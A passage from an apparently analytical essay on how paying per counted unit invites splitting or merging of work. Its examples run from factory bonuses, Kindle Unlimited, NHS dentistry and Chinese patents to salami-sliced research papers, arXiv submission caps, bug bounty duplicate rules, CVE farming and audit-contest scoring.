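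Compared with the first day, output rose by about 26% with the bonus and 9% with the encouraging letter alone, so the effect of the money was roughly 16%. The defect rate, defined as mistakes made divided by mistakes possible, was 0.9% at the start, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. The difference between the last two rates is only weakly significant (*p* = 0.06). A regression that compares each worker with herself gives a clearer result, with defects about 72% higher under the bonus than under the letter alone. That percentage is large partly because defects were so rare. Output net of defects still rose, so whether the bonus was worthwhile for the factories depends on what a defect costs them.

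The averages combine factories with very different results. Where people normally earned a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by about 29% more than the letter did, and the defect rate nearly doubled. Where they already earned piece rates, the bonus added less than 4% to output and had no statistically significant effect on defects. The published version, Hong and colleagues (2018), reports the same contrast in quality.

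Hong and colleagues suggest that the workers on piece rates were already producing nearly as much as they could. That seems plausible, but it doesn't mean piece rates are harmless once people are used to them. These workers may have given up some quality long before the study, and the researchers could not have detected that loss with a bonus that hardly changed output. The factories also made different products, and their normal pay systems were not randomly assigned.

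Traceability again seems to matter. Tanjim Hossain and John List ran an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, but with tasks whose quality the managers could observe. A bonus for quantity did not reduce quality on those tasks.

Like Safelite's installers, these workers could raise their count only by working faster or less carefully. The Fujian experiment is therefore good evidence that paying for quantity can lower quality, but it provides no evidence about whether workers split their work into more countable units.

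### Kindle Unlimited: from borrows to pages

Kindle Unlimited is an Amazon subscription that lets readers borrow as many e-books as they like. Amazon divides a monthly fund among the authors. Until July 2015 it paid them for each borrow, counted once the reader had got past 10% of the book. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, noted that a short story earned the same fee as a 500-page novel. Some writers responded with excerpts and very short works, and some published their books chapter by chapter.

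This is a nearly pure case of splitting. A 200-page novel published whole earns only one fee per reader, when the reader passes page 20. Published as ten 20-page chapters, it earns a fee for each chapter in which the reader finishes about two pages. Someone who reads the whole story brings in ten fees, and someone who gives up on page 45 brings in three. The author has to make nine more files and covers, and readers have to borrow the book in pieces. Because authors were sharing a fixed fund, the extra fees came largely at the expense of those who kept their novels whole.

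Amazon then changed the unit to a page read. According to the announcement, which BroadwayWorld reprinted, authors receive a share of the fund in proportion to the pages customers read, and each page counts only the first time a customer reads it. Amazon said authors had asked for payments to reflect the length of books and how much of them people read. Fortune (2015) noted that the new rule covered self-published titles exclusive to Amazon, so it did not change how most conventional publishers were paid.

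The first payments came to 0.578 cents per page, according to *Thoughts on Kindle Unlimited, V2* (2015), a blog post by the small publisher Dodecahedron Books. Because pay is proportional to pages read, the author earns $1.16 at that rate when a reader finishes the 200-page novel, whether it is published as one file or ten.

The change benefited authors whose books were long and held their readers. Overland's *Welcome to the jungle* (2015) quotes the thriller writer J. A. Konrath, who made $2,892 from one novel in July 2015 and thought he had done better than under the old rule because people tended to finish it. But Dodecahedron Books saw at once that authors now had a reason to write longer works, and calculated that its own books of 1,000 pages or more would earn about $6 per borrow. Amazon measured length in standardised pages, so large print did not help. An author could still stretch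 a story, but pages that nobody reached earned nothing.

Some authors found a way around that limit. Amazon's software at first inferred the number of pages read from the furthest point a reader had reached, so these authors packed several books into one file and put a link at the front that sent readers to the back. One click could then earn payment for hundreds of unread pages. Authors who had once earned more by splitting books could now earn more by combining them. This happened because the validity check failed, as it had with the rat tails in Hanoi. The proportional rule was not the cause, because pages that people really read earn the same in one file as in several. Amazon later limited payment to 3,000 pages per reader for each title, which caps the damage from any one file but does not make the pages it still pays for more likely to have been read.

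### NHS dentistry: what belongs in one course of treatment

The National Health Service (NHS) in England used to pay dentists a separate fee for each item of treatment, which rewarded them for doing more treatment whether or not patients needed it. In 2006 the NHS switched to a larger unit, the course of treatment, which includes an examination and all the work the dentist plans as a result. Each course earns a number of Units of Dental Activity (UDAs), and a practice agrees to deliver a certain number of UDAs a year for a fixed sum.

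For many years, any course of treatment that included fillings but no crowns, dentures or bridges earned 3 UDAs, however many fillings it included. This removed the old reason to overtreat but gave dentists two new ways to earn more for the same effort. They could do less within each course or spread the same work over several courses. Four fillings earned 3 UDAs in one course, 6 if split over two and 12 if split over four.

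In 2022 the NHS divided this band into three. The current glossary from its payments authority, NHSBSA (2026), gives 3 UDAs for a course with up to two fillings and 5 UDAs for a course with three or more. Four fillings now earn 5 UDAs in one course instead of 3, but they still earn 6 if split across two courses and 12 if split across four. Splitting them across two courses therefore gains 1 UDA rather than 3, which may not make up for the time another examination takes.

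The definition of a course is supposed to prevent this. If an examination finds four decayed teeth, all four fillings belong to the same course, so a dentist who wants to split the work has to leave some of it out of the plan and pretend to discover it later. The NHS has checked for this by looking at practices where an unusual number of patients start another course within 28 days. But patients may also come back because a filling has broken or another tooth has begun to hurt, so a high rate of return is a good reason to look at the records but doesn't prove that anyone split a course. Dentists have a clear incentive to split courses under the contract, but it is uncertain how much splitting occurs.

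The effect of setting the price of a unit too low is easier to see. Fissure sealants are thin plastic coatings that protect children's molars from decay. Dentistry's *NHS dental contract reform* reports the government's view that dentists were not using them enough, possibly because the single UDA they earned did not cover the time and materials. The latest reforms moved sealants to another band. A better rule against splitting would not have helped with this underprovision.

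The reforms of 2026 also made one of the units larger. NHS England's *NHS dentistry* defines a new "complex care pathway" as a single course of treatment that includes every service on a required list. Dentists therefore gain less by splitting the care of a patient with serious disease, but they will probably have a reason to judge that borderline patients qualify. The NHS will also have to decide what dentists should earn when a patient stops coming halfway through. The British Dental Association notes that the definition of an ordinary course of treatment also changed in April 2026, so the NHS was still revising the unit rule twenty years after adopting it.

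### Chinese patents: from applications to grants

A patent contains numbered claims, each describing something that nobody else may make or use without permission. An inventor with several related improvements can often file them together in one application or separately. Fees and lawyers' bills normally discourage separate filings.

China's national plan for 2011 to 2015 set a target of 3.3 invention patents per 10,000 people, and the next plan raised it to 12. Landslide (2022), a magazine of the American Bar Association, describes how local governments and high-tech parks offered money for filing patents to help meet these targets. In the splitting condition, a subsidy that covers the fees brings the filing cost close to zero. Any reward beyond that makes the cost negative, so the applicant profits from filing another patent even if it is worthless.

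Dang and Motohashi studied large and medium-sized Chinese companies and estimated that the subsidies raised their patent counts by more than 20%. They also found that companies with more patents still tended to spend more on research and have better financial results, so the count kept some of its meaning. A higher count is not in itself evidence of splitting, because subsidies can also lead companies to patent real inventions they would otherwise have kept secret, or to file trivial ones. Reports at the time described some applicants dividing inventions into smaller ones and others filing the same thing repeatedly, but these reports do not show how much of the increase each practice explains.

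The effects also depended on when the subsidy was paid. Subsidies for filing fees led to many applications that applicants abandoned before requesting examination. Some programmes paid only for granted patents, a stricter unit because an examiner has to agree that the invention is new. This raised the share of applications that succeeded, but partly because applicants narrowed their claims. A narrower patent is easier to get and worth less to its owner, but it earned the same reward. For example, a patent on a hinge with a particular spring and alloy is easier to get than a patent on the hinge alone.

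An applicant who gets a narrower patent may have split the invention and claimed the rest in further patents, or may have given up the rest, which lowers the quality of the unit. A payer who only counts grants cannot tell which happened. Dang and Motohashi proposed measuring the scope of a claim by counting its nouns, reasoning that each additional noun usually adds a condition and so reduces what the claim covers. A payer could apply a measure like this to all of a company's patents together. If each patent covers less but the total coverage is about the same as before, splitting is the likelier explanation. If the total has shrunk too, the company is probably just claiming less.

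## Publication counts and the splitting of studies

Researchers largely decide how much to put in one paper, just as patent applicants decide how much to put in one application. A trial that records pain, sleep and mood in the same patients can become one paper or three. If a university counts papers when it decides whom to promote, the same trial looks like three times as much work when it is split into three.

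### The least publishable unit

A least publishable unit is the smallest piece of work that a journal will accept, and salami slicing is the practice of cutting a study into such pieces. William Broad's 1981 *Science* article, *The publishing game*, made the first term widely known. *Publish and perish*, an essay in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, repeats Broad's example of James Watson, whom Harvard promoted to associate professor based on 18 publications, including his paper on the structure of DNA. By the time of the essay, most candidates needed at least 50.

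Eugene Garfield created the Science Citation Index, a database that made papers much easier to count. In *Opting Out of the Numbers Game*, he complained of "salami science" and blamed it largely on the pressure to publish many papers.

Unlike a duplicate, a slice of a study contains something new. Software that compares texts can catch many duplicates, but a paper on pain and another on sleep from the same study report different numbers, so an editor who doesn't know about the other paper has little chance of noticing that the study was split.

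### Paying by the paper

In 1995 the Australian government added publications to the formula that divides research money among universities. The formula counted papers without weighting them for quality. Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can* valued each paper at between $761 and $1,061. A university that published a study as three papers instead of one therefore gained roughly an extra $1,500 to $2,100. The government paid the universities, but Butler (2003) notes that many passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned it.

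South Africa also pays universities for research output, measured in units. An article in an approved journal earns one unit, which the authors' universities share, and a unit has been worth more than 100,000 rand. Adding co-authors therefore doesn't increase the total, but three papers by the same authors still earn three units. The Mail & Guardian points out that universities don't have to pass any of this money on to the researchers, though some, such as the University of Johannesburg, have chosen to.

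Many Chinese universities paid authors directly for publishing. Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu collected the bonus rules of 100 universities and found that in 2016 a paper in *Nature* or *Science* earned about $44,000 on average, and one in *PLOS ONE* just under $1,000. Given that gap, researchers had little reason to split a result good enough for *Nature*, but a researcher with an ordinary study could double the bonus by turning it into two papers for similar journals.

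In February 2020 China's science and education ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for individual papers and to judge researchers on a few representative works. If a committee reads only five papers, a sixth does not help the candidate, who benefits more from making those five as strong as possible. Decades earlier, Garfield had favoured a similar proposal from Marcia Angell, an editor at the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

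### The dispute over Australia

The best-known study of such a scheme is *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), by Linda Butler of the Australian National University. Using the Science Citation Index, Butler found that Australia's share of publications had risen by 25% in a decade, at a time when pressures on universities should have reduced output. Meanwhile, Australia fell from sixth to tenth among 11 developed countries in citation impact between 1988 and 1993, and the gap to ninth place kept widening. She concluded that the main cause was a growing culture of evaluation, in which universities received and distributed money based on the number of papers, with little attention to their quality.

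Her breakdown by journal is more direct evidence. Lab Online reports that she sorted journals into four groups by prestige. Between 1995 and 2000, the number of Australian university papers doubled in the least prestigious group and rose by half in the next. In the top two groups it rose by only 20%.

In 2017 Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström rejected this account. They repeated the analysis with longer time series and found that Australia had improved both its share of research output and the quality of that output after the funding reforms. They also reconstructed Butler's own data and found little evidence of a decline in it either. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, by van den Besselaar and Sandström, disputes a related study's conclusion that Norway's funding formula worked better than Australia's because it takes the quality of publications into account,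 and argues that the study's evidence supports the opposite conclusion.

The same journal published replies to the 2017 paper. Butler answered that her critics had misunderstood the Australian context. Diana Hicks, who studies research policy, wrote that it is hard to say in which year a policy should begin to affect what universities publish.

The dates are a problem for Butler's case, because the fall from sixth to tenth place was over by 1993, two years before publications entered the formula. Universities may have begun counting papers earlier, as part of the wider culture of evaluation that she blamed, but the formula cannot explain a fall that came before it. The growth in papers in lesser journals between 1995 and 2000 fits the timing better, but it is hard to know how much the formula contributed without the same figures for countries without such a formula. The critics' longer series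 has a different weakness, since it also covers later policy changes that may have raised quality for other reasons.

Average and total impact can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a country's researchers publish 100 papers a year that receive 10 citations each, and then add 50 weaker papers that receive 4 each. Total citations rise from 1,000 to 1,200 while the average falls from 10 to 8. The average alone would suggest damage, even though the original 100 papers are as good as before. This doesn't reconcile the two sides, because the critics found that quality had risen too. On balance, the claim that the formula made Australian research worse overall looks weak, but a shift towards lesser journals in the late 1990s is still plausible.

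Neither side measured splitting. An extra paper in a minor journal may be part of a larger study, or it may be a weak study that its authors would once have left unpublished. Distinguishing the two requires comparing papers that use the same data.

### Forty-three analyses of one antidepressant

Spielmans, Biehn and Sawrey (2009), in *A Case Study of Salami Slicing*, examined publications on duloxetine, an antidepressant made by Eli Lilly. They found 30 papers reporting clinical trials of the drug for depression and 43 pooled analyses, nearly all of which combined data from several trials. Eli Lilly employees coauthored 38 of the 43. Six of the trials each supplied data to 20 or more pooled analyses.

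Some of the divisions are hard to justify. One analysis compared the drug's safety in men and women, and another compared its efficacy in the same patients, again by sex. A third compared the responses of African-American and white patients, and a fourth used the same trials to compare Hispanic and white patients. None of the four found a meaningful difference.

A drug company can have a reason to split its studies even when no one is paid per paper. Each paper adds a favourable mention of the drug, and Spielmans and colleagues suggest that splitting helps the company reach more prescribers, because doctors read different journals and may not notice that several papers report much the same findings.

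The researchers did not estimate how many of the 43 papers were slices, because reviewers may disagree about whether, for example, two papers on a drug's safety would have been enough instead of seven. They recorded which trials and conclusions overlapped instead. They chose duloxetine because they had already noticed several similar papers about it. The study is good evidence that companies can reuse a few trials very heavily, but it can't show how common that is.

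Slicing does the most harm when someone reviews all the evidence on a treatment. Suppose two trials of equal size estimate that a drug improves depression by 5 points and by 1 point, each with a standard error of 2 points. Together they give an average of 3 points, with a standard error of about 1.4. If the first trial appears in three papers and the reviewer mistakenly counts it as three trials, the average rises to 4 points and the standard error falls to 1. The drug then looks more effective and better tested, even though the data are the same.

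Even a careful reviewer can't always trace a paper back to its trials. One of the duloxetine analyses drew on 64 trials and cited none of them individually.

### When several papers are better than one

Roberto Refinetti defended splitting in a short 1990 article, *In defense of the least publishable unit*, and there is a reasonable case for small papers. A paper with one result is quicker to review and read, and other people can use the result while the rest of the project continues. Different results may also interest different readers. A long manuscript about a case of plagiarism might contain one argument for statisticians and another for sociologists, and two papers would probably serve them better.

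A large number of papers from one project is weak evidence of slicing. In *Is there such a thing as "Least Publishable Unit"?*, Budd and Stewart found that biomedical researchers had each published several papers from work funded by a single grant from the US National Institutes of Health. But such grants usually pay for years of work, which should produce several papers. Big shared datasets should also produce several papers, because governments and charities pay for them so that many people can use them.

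A more useful test is whether readers would conclude something different if the results had stayed together. Separate papers on duloxetine and nausea and on duloxetine and suicidal thoughts seem fine by that test, since combining them would change neither answer. The two papers on men and women do worse, because a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug to a woman needs to know about both safety and efficacy. Splitting is most misleading when researchers search a dataset for associations, because the strength of any one finding depends on how many associations they tested.

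### One health survey, thousands of papers

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle. Anyone can download the data, and the latest release has more than 700 variables. The simplest kind of study tests whether one variable, such as the level of vitamin D in the blood, is associated with one health condition. Seven hundred variables make nearly 245,000 pairs. Most of these pairs would not be worth studying, but an author is unlikely to run out of ones that are.

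*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) reports a search that found 341 papers of this kind. An average of four appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The search was narrow, so the true numbers are probably higher.

Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers each linking it to a single factor, though a few of these factors were much the same. Researchers who test many factors in one study are supposed to apply a stricter standard, because some will look significant by chance. If 28 independent factors were all unrelated to depression, at least one would still pass the usual 5% threshold about three times in four. None of the 28 papers made this correction, since each reported on its own factor. When Suchak and colleagues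 applied it to all 28 findings together, only 13 were still significant.

Splitting the work increased the number of papers and also let 15 findings into print that would have failed the statistical test in a joint paper. Some of the 15 may still be true. The correction is also uncertain, because it assumed 28 tests and nobody knows how many other factors people tried and did not report. If there were many, fewer than 13 findings would have passed.

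This is only partly salami slicing in the original sense, because the 28 papers came from many people using the same data, not from one team dividing up its own study. Some cases are closer to the original meaning. One group submitted two papers on body shape at the same time, one about calcium deposits in the aorta and the other about cognitive impairment, and two journals accepted them. Authors can also get another paper from the same data by choosing different years. Two papers linked the same marker of inflammation to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data from 1999 to 2020 were available.

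Outright duplication has grown as well. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 411 NHANES papers that tested the same factor against the same condition in essentially the same population as another paper. Of these, 12 were published in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in a single year reported on the link between chronic kidney disease and a score that rates diet and lifestyle by their effect on oxidation in the body.

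Together, these papers can receive more citations than better ones. One NHANES study found that the association between low vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. Maupin and colleagues found three simpler papers that reported the association as real. Those three had 30 citations in total, while the better study had 2.

In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (2026), Spick, Onoja and colleagues examined 36 health data sources and found nine where publications had risen well above the earlier trend and titles had become more formulaic. Papers using these nine sources rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than the trend predicted. Among papers using one American database of deaths and diseases, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%. Spick and colleagues did not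 assess the papers individually, and some of the growth may have good causes, such as new data in the UK Biobank, so the excess should not be read as a count of bad papers.

Much of the increase came from authors in China. They wrote 292 of the 316 single-factor NHANES papers that Suchak and colleagues found from 2021 to 2024, but only 2 of the 25 from 2014 to 2020. Since the increase followed the 2020 restrictions on cash bonuses, bonuses are unlikely to be the main explanation. Papers can still help an author get a job or a promotion, and companies known as paper mills write them for sale. There is demand outside China too. Growth in papers based on TriNetX, a large network of medical records, came mostly from the United States.

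### What AI tools contributed

Richardson and Spick (2025), in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*, argue that open datasets, machine learning, cheaper computing and generative AI have together removed many of the steps that limited how fast anyone could produce a manuscript. Because each paper takes less work, a slice of a study that was once too thin to justify a month of writing may now be worth publishing if it takes only an afternoon. AI also makes duplicates harder to catch. Maupin and colleagues showed that language models could reword published papers enough to pass a standard plagiarism check.

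None of these studies could observe how authors had produced their papers, so it is unclear how much of the NHANES surge AI caused. The evidence is mostly about timing, which only partly fits AI as the cause. The first jump, from about four papers a year to 33, came in 2022, but ChatGPT was not released until that November. Free software for extracting and analysing NHANES data already existed by then, so AI probably sped up a practice that had started without it.

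### Rejections, checklists and caps

Journals first responded by refusing whole categories of papers. In September 2025 the non-profit publisher PLOS tightened its standards for studies of public health databases, citing salami slicing as one reason. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that both PLOS and Frontiers, another large publisher, no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone. This changes what counts as a paper, since an association in one public dataset is no longer enough. It also excludes good studies that need no other data.

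*Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* raises the question of how original a paper is if it republishes extracts from the tables behind a larger study. The journal requires authors to answer a set of questions about how they used the data. A reply, *Beyond "Epidemiological Alchemy" in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI*, objects that AI can produce these answers too. That seems right, and it is a general weakness of using paperwork to discourage splitting.

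Spick and colleagues would rather restrict access to some datasets and make researchers register their analyses in advance, which would at least show how many associations they had tested. But the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which owns NHANES, has said that the law requires it to make its data public by default. It leaves the integrity of published analyses to authors and journals (NCHS, 2026).

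The most direct limit on counts so far comes from arXiv, the main free archive for papers in physics, mathematics and computing, where most authors post work before peer review. Since 1 October 2026 it has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap while the archive improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, partly because AI tools make research and writing faster. The technology writer 闻乐 (2026) reports that arXiv complained of "salami papers" and "thin papers", and that rejected submissions also count toward the monthly limit.

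The cap probably does little to reduce ordinary slicing. Twenty-four papers a year is more than most researchers write, and someone with six slices of one study can post them over three months. The cap also applies only to the person who submits the paper. telescoper (2026), a blog on astronomy and academic life, predicts that large collaborations will get around it by having different co-authors submit. Some conferences prevent this by counting each paper toward every author's limit. CVPR, a major computer vision conference, limited each author to 25 submissions in 2025, which only the heads of very large groups are likely to reach.

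Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, the first month of the cap, about 4% more than in September. Doubling every two years is equivalent to growth of about 3% a month. One month is too little to judge the cap by, and submissions might have grown faster without it. But if most of the growth comes from many people who each post one or two papers, a limit of two a month will hardly affect it.

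## Bug bounties: deciding what counts as one vulnerability

Journal editors have no agreed way to decide whether two papers that seem to come from one study should have been a single paper. Companies that pay for reports of security flaws have a more definite basis for counting, because the software eventually has to be fixed. If one change fixes two reported flaws, there is a good case for paying once. Several large bug bounty platforms base their rules on this idea, though they apply it differently.

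### One mistake, 24 attacks

Suppose an online shop has 12 pages that all use the same function to display text from the page's web address. The function reads two parameters, which are named values in the address such as "id=7", and writes them onto the page in three separate lines of code. The programmer forgot to remove anything from them that a browser would run as code. This flaw, called cross-site scripting, lets an attacker send a customer a link that runs the attacker's code in the customer's browser.

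The attack works on every page with either parameter, so a tester can demonstrate 24 attacks. One change, cleaning both parameters at the top of the function, stops them all. If the shop pays $500 per flaw, it owes $12,000 if it counts each attack as a flaw, but only $500 if it counts each fix.

| Unit | Count | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Working attack (symptom) | 24 | $12,000 |
| Affected page | 12 | $6,000 |
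| Faulty line of code | 3 | $1,500 |
| Vulnerable parameter | 2 | $1,000 |
| Repair | 1 | $500 |

After the first attack, the tester needs only minutes to try the same text on the other pages. Hearing about more than one page still has some value to the shop, because a developer who sees a single report may patch that page and leave the function unchanged.

### The fix test

In *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports*, Anderson gives clients of the platform Intigriti a test for duplicates. A second report is a duplicate if the fix for the first would have fixed it too. If two parts of a website need two fixes, the reports are separate. The unit is therefore the root cause, the underlying flaw in the code whose repair removes all its symptoms.

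Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* sets out three principles that lead to much the same result. A valid finding that makes the company change something earns a reward. Similar flaws that need separate changes count as separate flaws. A large number of similar flaws is not in itself evidence of a common cause.

In one of Bugcrowd's examples, different parts of an application contain ten SQL injections, flaws that let an attacker's text run as a database command. Repairing one would probably leave the other nine, so the company should expect to pay for ten. In another example, a researcher finds cross-site scripting on 15 pages through three parameters. This usually earns three payments, since one function tends to handle each parameter on every page. But if the pages print their own address, any parameter will work, even an invented one. The company then needs only one fix,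 so the researcher earns one payment.

In the third example, a malicious website forges requests by making a logged-in customer's browser send commands to the shop. If none of the shop's 50 pages has any protection, switching it on may fix them all, and Bugcrowd would pay for one flaw. If only five pages lack protection, Bugcrowd would pay for five. The researcher therefore earns more when fewer pages are vulnerable, which follows from the principles because the company must find and repair five separate gaps.

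When Bugcrowd counts fixes, it counts changes to the application's own code. A company might stop all ten SQL injections at once by adding one firewall rule that blocks quotation marks, and could then claim that it had made one fix and owed one bounty. Bugcrowd rejects this argument because attackers regularly find ways around such filters, and the software behind the filter is as faulty as before.

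Even then, the count depends on how the programmer fixes the flaws. One programmer might patch ten database queries separately, and another might rewrite the application so that every query goes through one safe function. Bugcrowd suggests imagining that the researcher had reported only one of the ten. The company would most likely have patched one query, and nine flaws would have remained. This version of the test is better for researchers, because they don't earn less if the company later decides to rewrite everything. But applying it means predicting a repair that nobody made, and usually only the company knows its code well enough to do that.

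### Counting in the CVE catalogue

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability its own identifier, so people can tell which flaw they are discussing. The programme authorises software companies, research groups and others to assign the identifiers. It doesn't pay people for identifiers, but they list them on their CVs, so the catalogue works as a count-based reward in the form of reputation.

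The catalogue once used a coarser unit. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the old rule, under which flaws of the same type in the same version of a product shared one identifier. The programme also treated everything one person disclosed within 48 hours as a single disclosure, to avoid needless identifiers. But experts disagreed about what a "type" was, and working it out took research. HSSEDI proposed asking whether each flaw was "independently fixable" instead, and estimated that this would cut processing time by about 10%.

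MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, from the non-profit that runs the catalogue, explained that the phrase meant the vendor could fix one bug without fixing the others, regardless of what the vendor actually did. This keeps the programmer's choices from affecting the count. But a programmer at the online shop could clean the text separately on each of the 12 pages, so the test, read literally, would give 12 vulnerabilities for one faulty function. Under Intigriti's question, the count is one if the shop repairs the function and 12 if it patches the pages individually. Both tests seem to assume, without saying so, that the programmer makes the sensible repair.

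The current text, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026 and keeps the test. Flaws that the vendor could fix independently should get different identifiers. If one flaw occurs only because of another, the two count as one. The identifier belongs to the vulnerability, not the fix, so an unrepaired flaw still gets one. When a fix turns out to be incomplete, the organisation assigning identifiers may create a new one or reuse the old one. The rules also let that organisation decide how to interpret "independently fixable". In *The CVE program's new rules*, a commentary on an earlier revision, Semgrep complained that the rules were ambiguous about flaws in protocols, frameworks and other software that many products depend on.

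The default is to assign one identifier when it is unclear whether two flaws are independently fixable, but separate identifiers when it is unclear whether two products contain the same vulnerable code. Someone who wants many identifiers therefore does best to look for the same flaw in many products copied from one another.

Brian Martin, a long-standing maintainer of vulnerability databases, describes people doing this in *Blog Origins*, written as Jericho (2025), and calls it "CVE farming". One hobbyist programmer has published many small web applications built from nearly the same code, and a single SQL injection that occurs in 34 of them has 34 identifiers. By contrast, a single entry from 2022 covers 86 vulnerable parameters in one script, and another from 2004 covers 56 scripts in one product. An analyst who compares software by counting identifiers would give the copied flaw 34 times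 the weight of either entry.

The rules already forbid the 34 identifiers, because the products share the faulty code. Jericho blames the lack of checking. Requests through MITRE's form are largely automatic, and some people spread their requests over days or weeks so that nobody notices the pattern. Filing takes little effort, but security teams around the world have to read each new entry and decide whether it affects them.

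*An Analysis of the Efficacy of the Current Vulnerability Reporting Framework* (Shull, 2024) describes a similar case from 2020 involving Docker, a tool for packaging software. Within a week, the catalogue gained 24 identifiers for a problem recorded in 2019, and only four of them were later rejected as duplicates. Both accounts rely on striking examples, so they show that farming happens but not what share of the catalogue comes from it.

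### HackerOne's rule for systemic issues

HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* tells companies to pay for the value they receive, rather than the number of reports, when a flaw recurs across an application. Under its rule on these systemic issues, last updated in January 2026, the company pays the first three reports in full and then gives one discretionary bonus for all the rest. Companies can opt out of the standards.

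HackerOne illustrates the rule with a flaw in which a website shows a record to anyone who supplies its number, without checking whether they are allowed to see it. In one example, a researcher reports four vulnerable parameters in a large application. Fixing each one means changing a different line of code, and the researcher had to search through many safe parameters to find them. HackerOne does not consider this systemic, so the company pays for all four. In the other example, a researcher sends seven reports about a small application where a large share of the parameters have the flaw. The company pays for three and adds a bonus.

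At $1,000 per report, the first researcher earns $4,000 and the second earns $3,000 plus the bonus. The difference comes mainly from how widespread the flaw is. When most parameters are vulnerable, anyone who has seen the pattern can easily find another, and the company learns little from it.

HackerOne's rule differs slightly from the fix test. Under Bugcrowd's principles, the researcher would receive $7,000 if each of the seven flaws needed its own repair, but $1,000 if one repair fixed them all. In the second case, HackerOne would still pay $3,000 and perhaps a bonus. Its rule is in effect a compromise that makes less money depend on whether the flaws share a root cause. A researcher can still gain by splitting one systemic flaw, but can collect no more than three bounties and the bonus.

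Paying for three reports also roughly matches what each additional report is worth to the company. The first reveals a flaw, and the next two establish that it is part of a pattern. HackerOne makes exceptions for later reports that are unusually informative. A later report earns a full bounty if it changes how the company must fix the problem or finds the problem in a separate product line, and it may earn the bonus if it maps most of the affected places. Someone who finds twenty instances therefore has a reason to file three reports and list the other instances together, which is probably easiest for the company to handle.

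The weak point is the line between separate and systemic flaws. The company decides the classification and sets the bonus, and it saves $4,000 minus the bonus by calling the seven flaws systemic. When several researchers report the same systemic issue, the earliest reports have priority, which also gives researchers a reason to rush.

### Chains, stockpiling and held-back variants

Some flaws do little harm alone but a lot in combination. HackerOne gives the example of a flaw that could let an outsider send requests from a company's server, but only if combined with a redirect, which is a link on the company's site that forwards visitors to any address. HackerOne tells companies to pay for such a chain of flaws according to its overall impact.

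Suppose the redirect earns $100 alone, the server flaw earns nothing alone, and the two together earn $3,000. A researcher who finds the redirect has a good reason not to report it until they find another flaw to combine it with. Reporting early also risks letting someone else find the server flaw and collect the $3,000. Holding the redirect back for a combined report is merging, and it is dangerous here because criminals can exploit the redirect while the researcher waits.

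HackerOne forbids researchers to stockpile flaws for this purpose. It also advises companies to watch for separate reports that together form a chain and to pay bonuses for them. This advice may do more good than the ban, because the researcher would lose no money by filing the redirect in March if he or she could count on receiving the other $2,900 later. But HackerOne doesn't require companies to make a further payment for a redirect they already knew about, and says only that the best programmes do so.

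Researchers can also gain by holding back variants of a flaw. Under HackerOne's standards, someone who gets around a completed fix has found a new vulnerability and earns a new bounty. A researcher who knows three inputs that trigger the same flaw could report one, wait for a fix that blocks only that input, and then report the next. HackerOne prohibits this too, and suggests a bonus for reports that include the extra inputs from the start. DoorDash requires researchers to report all the variants they know of at the same time. Such bans are hard to enforce because nobody else can tell when the researcher discovered a variant.

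Paying for these later reports is still worthwhile because it gives companies a financial reason to fix the root cause. In HackerOne's example, a company responds to a cross-site scripting report by adding a firewall rule and leaving the code alone. The researcher finds another input that works, and the company pays the full bounty again. If the company had fixed the root cause the first time, there would have been no variant to pay for.

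### Sharing a prize among several finders

Most bug bounty programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a second copy earns nothing. In an audit contest, by contrast, many people examine the same software, usually a program that handles money on a blockchain, during a fixed period, and everyone who finds a given flaw earns points for it. The organisers then divide a pot of money in proportion to points. This gives participants a reason to file the same flaw under several names, much as a badly designed block reward gives Bitcoin miners a reason to open several accounts.

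The remedy is to reduce the points as the number of copies, *n*, goes up. Cantina's *Scoring System* gives 10 points for a severe flaw and prints this formula for each person's share:

Full points / (1 + 0.8(*n* − 1)).

With two copies, each would earn 10/1.8, or about 5.6 points. A sole finder who filed under two names would collect about 11.1 points, or 111% of the full amount. With more names, the total would approach 125%.

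Cantina probably doesn't use this formula, because the examples beside it do not fit. They give 4.5 points each for two copies and 2.7 each for three, where the formula gives 5.6 and 3.8. The examples match another rule exactly:

Full points × 0.9^(*n* − 1) / *n*.

*The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* (Drastic Watermelon, 2025) attributes this second rule to both Cantina and its competitor Sherlock. Under this rule, the total reward for all copies of a finding falls as their number rises, so a sole finder who files twice collects only 90% of what one filing would earn. Code4rena's *Awarding* describes a steeper version, using 0.85 instead of 0.9, and gives resistance to false identities as one of its main aims.

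Drastic Watermelon noticed that the protection fails once somebody else has found the same flaw. Under the 0.9 rule, two honest finders get 45% each. If one of them submits the flaw again under a second name, each of the three copies is worth 27%, so that person collects 54% and the honest finder gets only 27%.

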